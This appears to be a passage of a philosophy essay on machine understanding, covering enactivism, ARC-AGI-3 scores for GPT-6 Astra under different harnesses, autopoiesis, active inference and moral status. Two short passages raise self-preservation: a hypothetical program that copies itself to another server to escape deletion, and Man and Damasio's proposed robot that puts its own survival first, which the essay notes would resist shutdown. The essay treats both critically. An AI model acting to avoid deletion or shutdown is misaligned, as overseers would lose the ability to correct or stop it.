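A version of Held and Hein's carousel could fill part of this gap. Researchers could train two copies of a model, one while it works with a file system and the other on the same commands and results, presented as a record of someone else's work. They could then use probes to test whether each copy's internal activity tracks which files exist, and alter that activity to see whether the next command changes. If only the copy that had acted kept track of the files, that would be the first direct evidence that a language model gains something from acting that it can't get from reading.

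Van Duijn and colleagues also stress that an answer can be true of the whole system but false of the language model alone. An agent can keep its world model outside its weights and internal activity, as a map in a file or a program it writes to simulate its surroundings, and consult it when needed. They compare this to the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers's case of a person who uses a notebook as memory. This helps researchers, who can open the file and read it.

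### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, is close to the test of engagement that Rafiee and Sutton requested. It consists of unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions. After each action, the player gets a new picture of the board, which a model receives as text, and can see which level it is on. The player must work out what the controls do, what the aim is, and how to reach it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says the two earlier versions of the benchmark measured "passive fluid intelligence", while this one requires a system to adapt to a new environment as it goes.

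No amount of watching the opening screen reveals what a key does, so the player has to choose informative actions. Pezzulo and colleagues describe this in terms of expected information gain:

expected gain = *H*(before) − average *H*(after)

where *H* is the entropy of the player's beliefs. Suppose a player has picked up a key and thinks it equally likely that the key opens the door and that it does nothing. Its uncertainty is 1 bit. Trying the door will settle the question, so the expected gain is 1 bit, while walking into a wall that it has already tested gains nothing. If even the right key worked only half the time, trying the door once would gain only about 0.31 bits, because a door that stayed shut would leave the question open. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are deterministic, so one well-chosen test often settles a question that would take many tests outside a game.

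People can solve all of the games. When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on the standard harness, which presents the games to every company's models in the same way. Newer models have come out since, including GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi's *AI #197* calls the latest frontier model, and they may score higher.

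The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people. The foundation had about 500 members of the public play the games. Astra, on a harness that let it keep more of its earlier work, took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. This contradicted the foundation's expectation before the release that AI systems would still need many more actions than people even after they learned to finish the games.

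The comparison favours Astra in one respect, because it had already trained on far more text, and probably far more practice problems, than any person could get through in a lifetime. The result therefore shows only that Astra needed little experience of each new game on top of that training.

### The same weights, 62.7% and 99.9%

On that other harness, the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 99.9%. The two figures come from the same model and the same set of games. The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes that it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next, and condenses the record when it grows too long. The scores depended on how much reasoning the testers allowed:

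| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with no reasoning effort on the adapter than with maximum effort on the standard harness. TNW also corrects a comparison it had printed between Astra's 99.9% and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The 7.8% came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness.

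OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol, described in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves but not the plans behind them, so it kept having to work out the game again. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on these games. OpenAI has an interest in showing its model at its best, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support the same conclusion.

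The model's weights were the same throughout, so a feedback theorist can fairly say that these results show how much depends on the organisation of the loop. Both harnesses give the model everything it needs from the game, but they differ in what the system keeps of its own earlier thinking. Better memory of its plans, without richer contact with the world, raised Astra's result from about three-fifths of the maximum to nearly all of it. This improvement is awkward for the view that skilled engagement makes internal states unimportant.

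Astra's notes also pose a problem for this view. Astra invented a shorthand for the games, and one entry, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", records the turn, where the player is, that it is carrying nothing, and which way it faces. Such a note can be false, and Astra uses it when the next move depends on more than the current picture. Researchers could test how much the note matters by changing "west" to "east" and watching the next move, as Li and colleagues did with the discs in the Othello network. This would be easier than with Othello because the notes can be read directly.

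On a third harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could also write and run programs. In a maze game with guards and patrols, it wrote one program to find paths, then others for combat and for the patrols' movements, and another to check its predictions against what it observed. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model, but Astra built a model of the game and used its observations to correct it.

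### Does success count for the feedback account?

A single verdict isn't possible, because "the feedback account" covers claims that these results affect in different ways.

The findings fit the claim that dealing with something unfamiliar requires acting and noticing what happens. Astra had to experiment in each game, and its score depended heavily on whether it could use earlier results. These findings also fit active inference, according to which internal models exist to guide action. But they don't confirm that theory in particular, since any theory in which agents use models to plan would predict much the same notes and programs.

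There is less support for the claims that control makes representation unnecessary and that a system built on passive training can only continue familiar patterns. Rafiee and Sutton, following Goddu and colleagues, write that a system that has learned the regularities of traffic lights has nothing else to rely on when a light breaks, whereas an enactive system can intervene and explore when its expectations fail. They call this a difference in kind. Astra's training began with text, yet it explores and revises its expectations when a game violates them. One can reasonably reply that its later training was interactive, but then further training can close the gap between the two kinds of system.

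Acting is also limited in what it can contribute to a system like this while it is in use. When the weights are fixed, a model's output depends only on the weights and on what the harness feeds in. If a harness gave a second copy of Astra the complete record of the first copy's play, including the preserved reasoning, the second copy would be exactly as well prepared for the next level, even though it had never made a move. As with the technician's log, the record has to come from someone's actions, but not necessarily the learner's. In an animal, practice also changes muscles, habits and brain in ways that a transcript can't pass on. A feedback theorist who accepts this can still say that understanding lies in engaging with the game while it is going on, not in having a history of it.

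The benchmark does not show whether Astra has standards of its own. Astra has to work out the aim of each game, which is harder than being told it, but the designers chose that aim and OpenAI trained the model to pursue such aims. ARC Prize says that Astra's score does not show it to be artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have closed rules and fixed goals, unlike most situations people face.

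Some of the critics' replies to these successes are consistent with their earlier positions, even if they look like retreats. Searle rejected the robot reply in 1980, so he would not be changing his criterion if he said that a sorting robot understands nothing. Enactivists required self-maintenance long before language models existed. Bender and Koller argued about systems trained on text alone, and a tool-using agent is no longer such a system.

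A critic has changed the criterion if he once cited models' failures in new situations as evidence that they don't understand, and now says that success in new situations was never relevant. He may have good reasons for the new position, but he can no longer use those failures as evidence. Defenders are also inconsistent if they blamed a poor harness for the 0.50% result in March but attribute the 99.9% result in September to the model alone.

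## Does understanding require a living body with something at stake?

GPT-6 Astra loses nothing when it fails a game. Its weights don't change, and the harness can restart it a minute later. Many enactivists think this separates AI systems from animals more deeply than any difference in skill. They hold that things can matter only to a system that must keep itself in existence, and that a system to which nothing matters can't understand anything. *Living systems*, a critique of this position, attributes it mainly to Varela, Thompson and Ezequiel Di Paolo. It treats Noë, Hutto and Myin separately because they count as enactivists for other reasons.

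### Jonas on torpedoes and metabolism

The argument began partly as a reply to cybernetics. The philosopher Hans Jonas took up the target-seeking torpedo, which Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had called purposeful, and asked whether it contained anything that could have the purpose. Froese and Ziemke (2009) explain his answer in *Enactive artificial intelligence*. A torpedo still exists when it lies idle in a storeroom, but an organism can't lie idle, because its parts keep breaking down and it has to rebuild them with material and energy from outside. For an organism, Jonas wrote, "to be going is its very existence". He concluded that an organism, unlike a torpedo, is concerned with continuing to exist.

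Grey Walter's tortoise, a robot that returned to its hutch to recharge, seems to have had something at stake, but less than a living animal does. If it missed the hutch and stopped on the carpet, Walter could carry it to the charger and have the same tortoise back, whereas nobody can revive a mouse that has starved.

Some organisms make the contrast between living things and machines less sharp. A tardigrade, an animal no more than about a millimetre long, can dry out, show almost no metabolism for years, and revive in water. Jonas's defenders can reply that the animal had to build its body before it dried out and has to repair it afterwards. That seems fair, but it shifts the emphasis to the organism making its own body, and away from its metabolism never stopping.

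### How self-production is meant to yield a norm

In the 1970s the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela named this kind of self-production autopoiesis. In a cell, chemical reactions make the molecules of the membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals close enough together for the reactions to continue. Enactivists call such a network precarious, because each process would run down without the others. Froese and Ziemke trace the idea to Kant, who observed that the parts of a tree produce one another. The parts of a watch also exist for one another's sake, but they don't produce one another.

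Maturana and Varela at first denied that autopoiesis gave living things purposes, but Varela later changed his mind. In 2002 he and Andreas Weber argued that a system that makes itself also sets a standard, by which whatever helps it continue is good for it and whatever hinders it is bad. This standard is an intrinsic norm because it arises from how the system is organised and nobody has to assign it.

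Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, argued that self-production (autopoiesis) isn't enough. A cell either produces itself or doesn't, so autopoiesis alone distinguishes only life from death. Suppose a cell has 100 units of energy, burns 2 a minute and takes in 1. It will die after 100 minutes. At minute 60 it still has 40 units and is still producing itself, so if self-production is the only standard, nothing is wrong yet.

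Di Paolo's remedy was adaptivity, a system's capacity to tell whether a change is moving it towards or away from the limit of what it can survive, and to act to reverse changes that move it towards that limit. If the cell detects at minute 60 that its store is falling and swims to a place where it takes in 3 units a minute, the store begins to rise by 1 unit a minute. Conditions can be better or worse for this cell long before they become fatal.

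The theory needs both parts because a system can have one without the other. A candle flame helps to sustain itself, since its heat vaporises the wax that feeds it, but it does nothing about a shortage of wax. A thermostat regulates a room but makes no part of itself. A bacterium makes its own parts and also regulates its food supply by swimming towards sugar. Di Paolo, Rohde and De Jaegher (2007), in *Horizons for the Enactive Mind*, call the result sense-making. The sugar is significant only because the bacterium needs it as food.

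We can doubt whether something is good for a system just because the system needs it. A cell needs sugar to continue, but a flame also needs wax, and hardly anyone thinks that going out is bad for the flame. Adaptivity shows that the cell acts to prevent its own end, but the claim that this end is bad from the cell's point of view goes further. Froese and Ziemke concede that this claim doesn't follow by logical necessity and ask readers to judge it by how coherent the resulting theory is.

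Barrett raises another difficulty in a conference paper on enactive value. Varela's original framework was purely proscriptive, meaning it only ruled out what an organism can't survive. Barrett finds it unclear whether Weber and Varela went beyond this, and thinks adding adaptivity doesn't settle the matter. The question matters for understanding because a norm that only forbids death gives a mouse no reason to prefer one safe route to another, and most of what people understand concerns differences that don't affect survival.

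### A hunger signal and hunger

Some roboticists give a robot an input labelled "hunger" that rises as its battery runs down. Froese and Ziemke discuss a robot with one such input for hunger and another for thirst, and deny that it wants to drink. In their view, such inputs only complicate the function that turns sensor readings into movements, and the labels mean something only to the engineer. They would say the same of the scores in reinforcement learning.

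A rat's body depends on its hunger signal being right, while a robot's body does not depend on its battery gauge in this way. If a surgeon could reverse the rat's hunger, the rat would avoid food and die. If an engineer reverses the robot's gauge, the robot will avoid the charger and stop, but it will be intact when someone finds it.

An engineer could give the robot something to lose by making its memory and control program erase themselves when the battery is flat. Di Paolo and colleagues would still object that a designer had specified the robot's identity, and that such a system follows a fixed course however flexibly it behaves. But this objection is about who made the robot rather than what it stands to lose. A machine could meet one requirement without the other, and enactivists often cite whichever one a given machine fails to meet.

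### Building a machine that can fail for itself

Froese and Ziemke require an enactive AI system to generate and sustain its own identity under precarious conditions, and to regulate its interactions with its surroundings so that it stays viable. The designer's job is then to arrange conditions in which an agent can form. By this standard, the robots of the time did not even count as individuals. Froese (2007), in *On the Role of AI in the Ongoing Paradigm Shift*, points out that in experiments with artificial evolution, the researcher decides what counts as one individual. The same is true of language model agents today, since whether "the agent" means the weights, the harness or a single conversation depends on what an observer wants to know.

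Froese thought researchers could learn something without creating life, by starting with systems that contain some self-sustaining structure. Di Paolo had already built one in simulation, using an idea close to Ashby's homeostat. He evolved a robot to approach lights, and gave its artificial neurons a rule that changed their connections whenever their activity left a fixed range. When he swapped the robot's left and right light sensors, it at first steered away from the lights but eventually learned to approach them again, although its evolution had not prepared it for the swap. This is good evidence that internal stability can support adaptation. The robot was maintaining its neurons' activity and did not need light, so the experiment gives no reason to think the robot cared about lights.

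In their 2019 paper, *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio object that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals leaves open "whose goals?" They propose that an intelligent agent should put self-preservation above its other goals. They would build a robot from soft materials that can tear and are filled with sensors, and have it learn to connect what happens outside with the state of its own body. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they think the robot would then have to develop feelings to guide it away from danger.

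They expected such machines to have an equivalent of feeling and to cope better with varied surroundings. These two predictions need separate evidence. A robot that senses a tear in its skin and stops pulling will probably last longer, and engineers could measure that. But the robot might not feel the signal that makes it stop, any more than a car feels its oil warning. It would also fall short of Froese and Ziemke's standard, because it can be damaged but doesn't make its own skin.

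### Habits and expected free energy

Because a metabolising robot is hard to build, some enactivists look for precariousness in behaviour instead of chemistry. *The Problem of Meaning*, by Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), gives the example of smoking. Smoking strengthens the bodily processes that keep the smoker smoking, so the habit sustains itself even while it harms the body. The habit fades if the smoker stops for long enough. If a robot acquired such habits, situations could be good or bad for it depending on whether they let the habits continue.

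Kiverstein and colleagues propose active inference as the mathematics for such an agent. Minimising free energy at each moment would be too weak a condition. Two pendulums that hang from the same beam come to swing in time, and the theory can describe each of them as inferring the other's movement. So the proposal is that an agent must choose among courses of action by their expected free energy. With the sign reversed, this quantity is the value of an action:

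value = average of log₂ *p*(what the agent would sense) + expected information gain

Here *p* is high for sensations the agent prefers. Their example is a simulation by Alexander Tschantz and colleagues of a bacterium that can run straight on or tumble to face a new direction. Suppose *p* is 0.8 for rising sugar and 0.2 for falling sugar. If running has a 50% chance of leading to rising sugar, its value is about −1.32 bits. If tumbling has a 45% chance, its value by the same calculation is about −1.42 bits. But if the agent also expects to learn 0.3 bits about what tumbling does, the total for tumbling rises to −1.12 bits, and it tumbles. Once it has little left to learn, it runs. Kiverstein and colleagues take the change in free energy over time as a signal to the agent of how well it is doing, and hence as a minimal form of adaptivity.

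Calling this an intrinsic norm is also a problem because somebody had to choose the values 0.8 and 0.2. If a programmer swaps them, the agent will move away from sugar and minimise expected free energy just as well. A real bacterium with reversed preferences would starve, but the simulated one has no metabolism and cannot starve. The principle of minimising expected free energy therefore specifies how to pursue preferences but, like a reward function, leaves open where they come from.

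Other enactivists object to the mathematics. Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer argued in 2022 that free-energy models describe systems that keep returning to the same set of states, whereas organisms change what they are, as a caterpillar does. Miguel Aguilera and colleagues analysed a simple class of systems and found that the theory's assumptions require agent and environment to influence each other symmetrically. Enactivists think agency requires an asymmetry, because the agent regulates the exchange. Kiverstein and colleagues answer that the equations are idealisations, which a real system can violate for a time and still obey on average. This is a reasonable defence of the equations as a description of long-run behaviour, but a weaker defence of the proposal. If an agent violates the equations exactly when it changes how it deals with its surroundings, they leave out the regulation that was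 supposed to make it an agent.

The standard of self-sustaining habits may also be too easy to meet. Imagine a short program that a server deletes every night unless the program has renewed its own licence that day. The program also checks how much time is left and copies itself to another server when renewal looks unlikely. It persists only through what it does and responds to how close it is to being deleted, but few people would say that anything matters to it. Enactivists can reply that the program doesn't make the server or the electricity it needs. But animals don't make the oxygen they need either, so enactivists have to specify how much of itself a system must make.

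Recent work on biologically inspired AI mostly does not address this question. In *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, Pezzulo and Levin (2026) define intelligence as reaching a fixed goal by variable means. They draw design principles from organisms, such as building a system from parts that are themselves active and having the system continually rebuild its abilities. They give the example of tadpoles with an eye transplanted to the tail, which can use it to learn from light even though it connects to the spinal cord rather than directly to the brain. They also describe flatworms whose heads disintegrate in a barium solution and which then grow new heads that work in it.

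Pezzulo and Levin compare agents by the size of the goals they can pursue in space and time, which they call a "cognitive light cone". A bacterium's covers the sugar nearby, while a person's may cover food prices in the next century. At the bottom of the scale a goal is just the set point of a homeostatic system. Their examples are impressive evidence that living material is good at solving problems no designer foresaw. But they treat life as a source of methods, and a machine that borrowed the methods without being alive would satisfy them. (They declare that Levin's laboratory receives money from a company that hopes to develop AI of this kind.)

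### A false proof and a stranger's grief

If meaning comes from self-maintenance, the theory should help explain what it is to understand mathematics. Di Paolo and colleagues acknowledge that critics see enactivism as confined to simple skills, and quote the complaint that it can't explain how someone prepares for a maths final. They reply that what enactivism can't yet explain doesn't necessarily require representations. They also suggest that human thought may begin to detach from immediate needs in play, when children give things new meanings.

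A more serious problem than the missing explanation is that being right can conflict with what keeps a person going. Suppose a mathematician has built her career on a theorem, and a student finds a gap in the proof. Her income, reputation and daily habits would be disrupted less if the proof were sound. But it isn't, and to understand it she has to see that. So what keeps her going can't be the standard for whether she is right about the proof.

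Enactivists can say that a community of mathematicians maintains the standard for proofs, and that only living people could have formed such a community. That may be true, but it concerns how mathematics arose, and leaves open whether a newcomer has to be alive to follow a proof.

Grief is a better case for the enactivists. A passer-by who meets a stranger crying outside a hospital may understand a good deal about the stranger's grief because she also has people she could lose. A system with nothing to lose can describe grief and predict which remarks will hurt, but it seems to miss something. Metabolism doesn't explain what is missing, though, because a bacterium has a metabolism and doesn't understand grief. The stranger's loss doesn't threaten the passer-by's survival either. She understands it better because she has felt attachment and loss herself. The case therefore supports a link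 between feeling and one kind of understanding, but it supports a link between life and that understanding only if feeling requires life.

### Why should evolution's norms count?

Natural selection shaped bacteria to seek sugar, much as training shapes a model to pass tests. If the model's standard doesn't count because it came from outside the model, then the bacterium's standard doesn't seem to count either.

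Enactivists can reasonably answer that an intrinsic norm doesn't depend on history. If lightning assembled a working bacterium, the bacterium would need sugar from its first moment, even though teleosemantics would deny its states any content. But if history doesn't matter, enactivists lose one of their favourite objections to AI, which rejects a model's standard on the ground that a company put it there. They have to argue instead that the model's continued existence doesn't depend on meeting the standard, which is true of weights stored on a disk.

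Organisms also follow norms that don't serve their own survival. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, and Pacific salmon die after they spawn. Natural selection easily explains both, because the behaviour spreads the animals' genes or those of their relatives. Self-maintenance explains them only if the individual being maintained is the colony or the lineage, but then the stinging bee would have no goal of her own, which seems strange. Either some intrinsic norms come from selection after all, or self-maintenance is one source of norms among several.

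### Would a simulated organism qualify?

Kiverstein and colleagues worry that their own agent might only model autonomy. The same worry would apply to a computer simulation of a bacterium, even if it included every molecule of the membrane and the sugar and the slow decay of every part. The simulation would still exchange no matter or energy with its surroundings.

Froese and Shigeru Taguchi argued in 2019 that simulation can't solve the problem of meaning, because an organism exists through what it does, while a simulated one exists because a computer is running. They added that the simulated world is fully deterministic, so meaning can't affect what happens in it, and concluded that some indeterminacy is necessary. This second argument is weak, because connecting the simulation to a Geiger counter would make it unpredictable, but it's hard to see why random clicks should make sugar matter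 to a simulated organism.

The argument about existence is stronger. A program can govern a real steam engine because governing requires only the right signals at the right times. But a system that produces itself must make the material it consists of, and the simulated bacterium makes none of the chips it runs on. It is therefore reasonable to deny that the simulated bacterium is alive.

Functionalists will reject this because they hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. On their view, a brain of silicon would have the same thoughts as a brain of cells if its parts affected one another in the same way. They can add that enactivists already think this way about life. Froese and Ziemke treat metabolism as one chemical form of a more general organisation, so they can't object in principle to other materials.

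Enactivists answer that the organisation they care about includes a system's making of its own parts. Other materials may work, but the system has to build itself, and a program running on a finished machine doesn't. This position is consistent, and it would admit an artificial cell or a robot that mined its own metal and rebuilt itself. But it answers the functionalist only about life. To get from "the simulation isn't alive" to "the simulation doesn't understand", enactivists need the premise that understanding requires life, which is the claim in dispute. If someone connected the simulated bacterium's outputs to a tiny motor in a real pond, it could find real sugar as well as any bacterium, and whatever it still lacked wouldn't affect how it did so.

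### Seth's biological naturalism

The neuroscientist Anil Seth makes a similar argument about consciousness in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), where he questions the assumption that the right computation would be enough to make a machine conscious. One can separate a computer program from the machine that runs it and run it on another. Seth doubts that anyone can separate what a brain does from the brain in this way, because what a neuron does is closely tied to how it keeps itself alive. Replacing neurons one by one with silicon parts, as in a well-known thought experiment, may be impossible if the parts have to do everything that neurons do.

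Seth also draws on a version of the predictive theory behind active inference. Brains predict the state of the body in order to regulate it, and Seth thinks that emotion and the basic feeling of being a living body come from these predictions. He then links the predictions to metabolism. He concludes that conscious AI is unlikely along current lines of development, but would become more plausible if AI systems became more like brains or living things.

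The argument shows that we can't take the computational view of consciousness for granted, but it is less convincing as evidence that consciousness requires life. All the uncontroversial examples of consciousness are alive, but they also have nervous systems, and most living things, such as grass, show no sign of consciousness. If consciousness depends on regulating a body, we don't yet know whether metabolism itself contributes or is only how animals came to have bodies that need regulating. Seth argues that his view should be taken seriously and doesn't claim to have proved it.

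His thesis also leaves the question of understanding largely open. He distinguishes intelligence from consciousness and thinks people are too quick to infer one from the other. If he is right, a system could grasp what depends on what in lamps, tides or proofs without feeling anything.

### Interests and moral status

If having interests means only that things can go better or worse for a system by a standard of its own, then on the enactivist account a bacterium has interests and a language model has none. Yet people kill millions of bacteria when they wash their hands, and hardly anyone thinks this wrongs the bacteria. Having interests in this biological sense doesn't seem to be enough for moral status, which something has when how it is treated matters for its own sake.

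Many philosophers think that moral status requires sentience, the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. If so, the enactivist requirement affects how we should treat AI systems only if it bears on whether they are conscious. If Seth is right that consciousness depends on life, present systems probably have no morally important interests. If he is wrong, a system could suffer without a metabolism, and its suffering would matter even if it had not made its own parts. Other philosophers do not require sentience. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argue that, on several leading theories of wellbeing, some language agents may already have wellbeing because they have beliefs and desires. On this view, the dispute about whether feedback gives a system goals has direct moral consequences.

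How much something understands does not settle how much it matters morally. A newborn baby matters a great deal even though it understands very little. If moral status depends on sentience, a system that understood all of physics but felt nothing might matter no more than a library. So we can't conclude from a language model's lack of understanding that we may treat it as we like, or from its passing every test of understanding that switching it off would be wrong.

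Man and Damasio's proposal would make these questions more urgent. A robot built to put its own preservation above its other goals would have a motive to resist being switched off, which is undesirable in a powerful machine. If it also came to have feelings, its builders would have created something they could harm.
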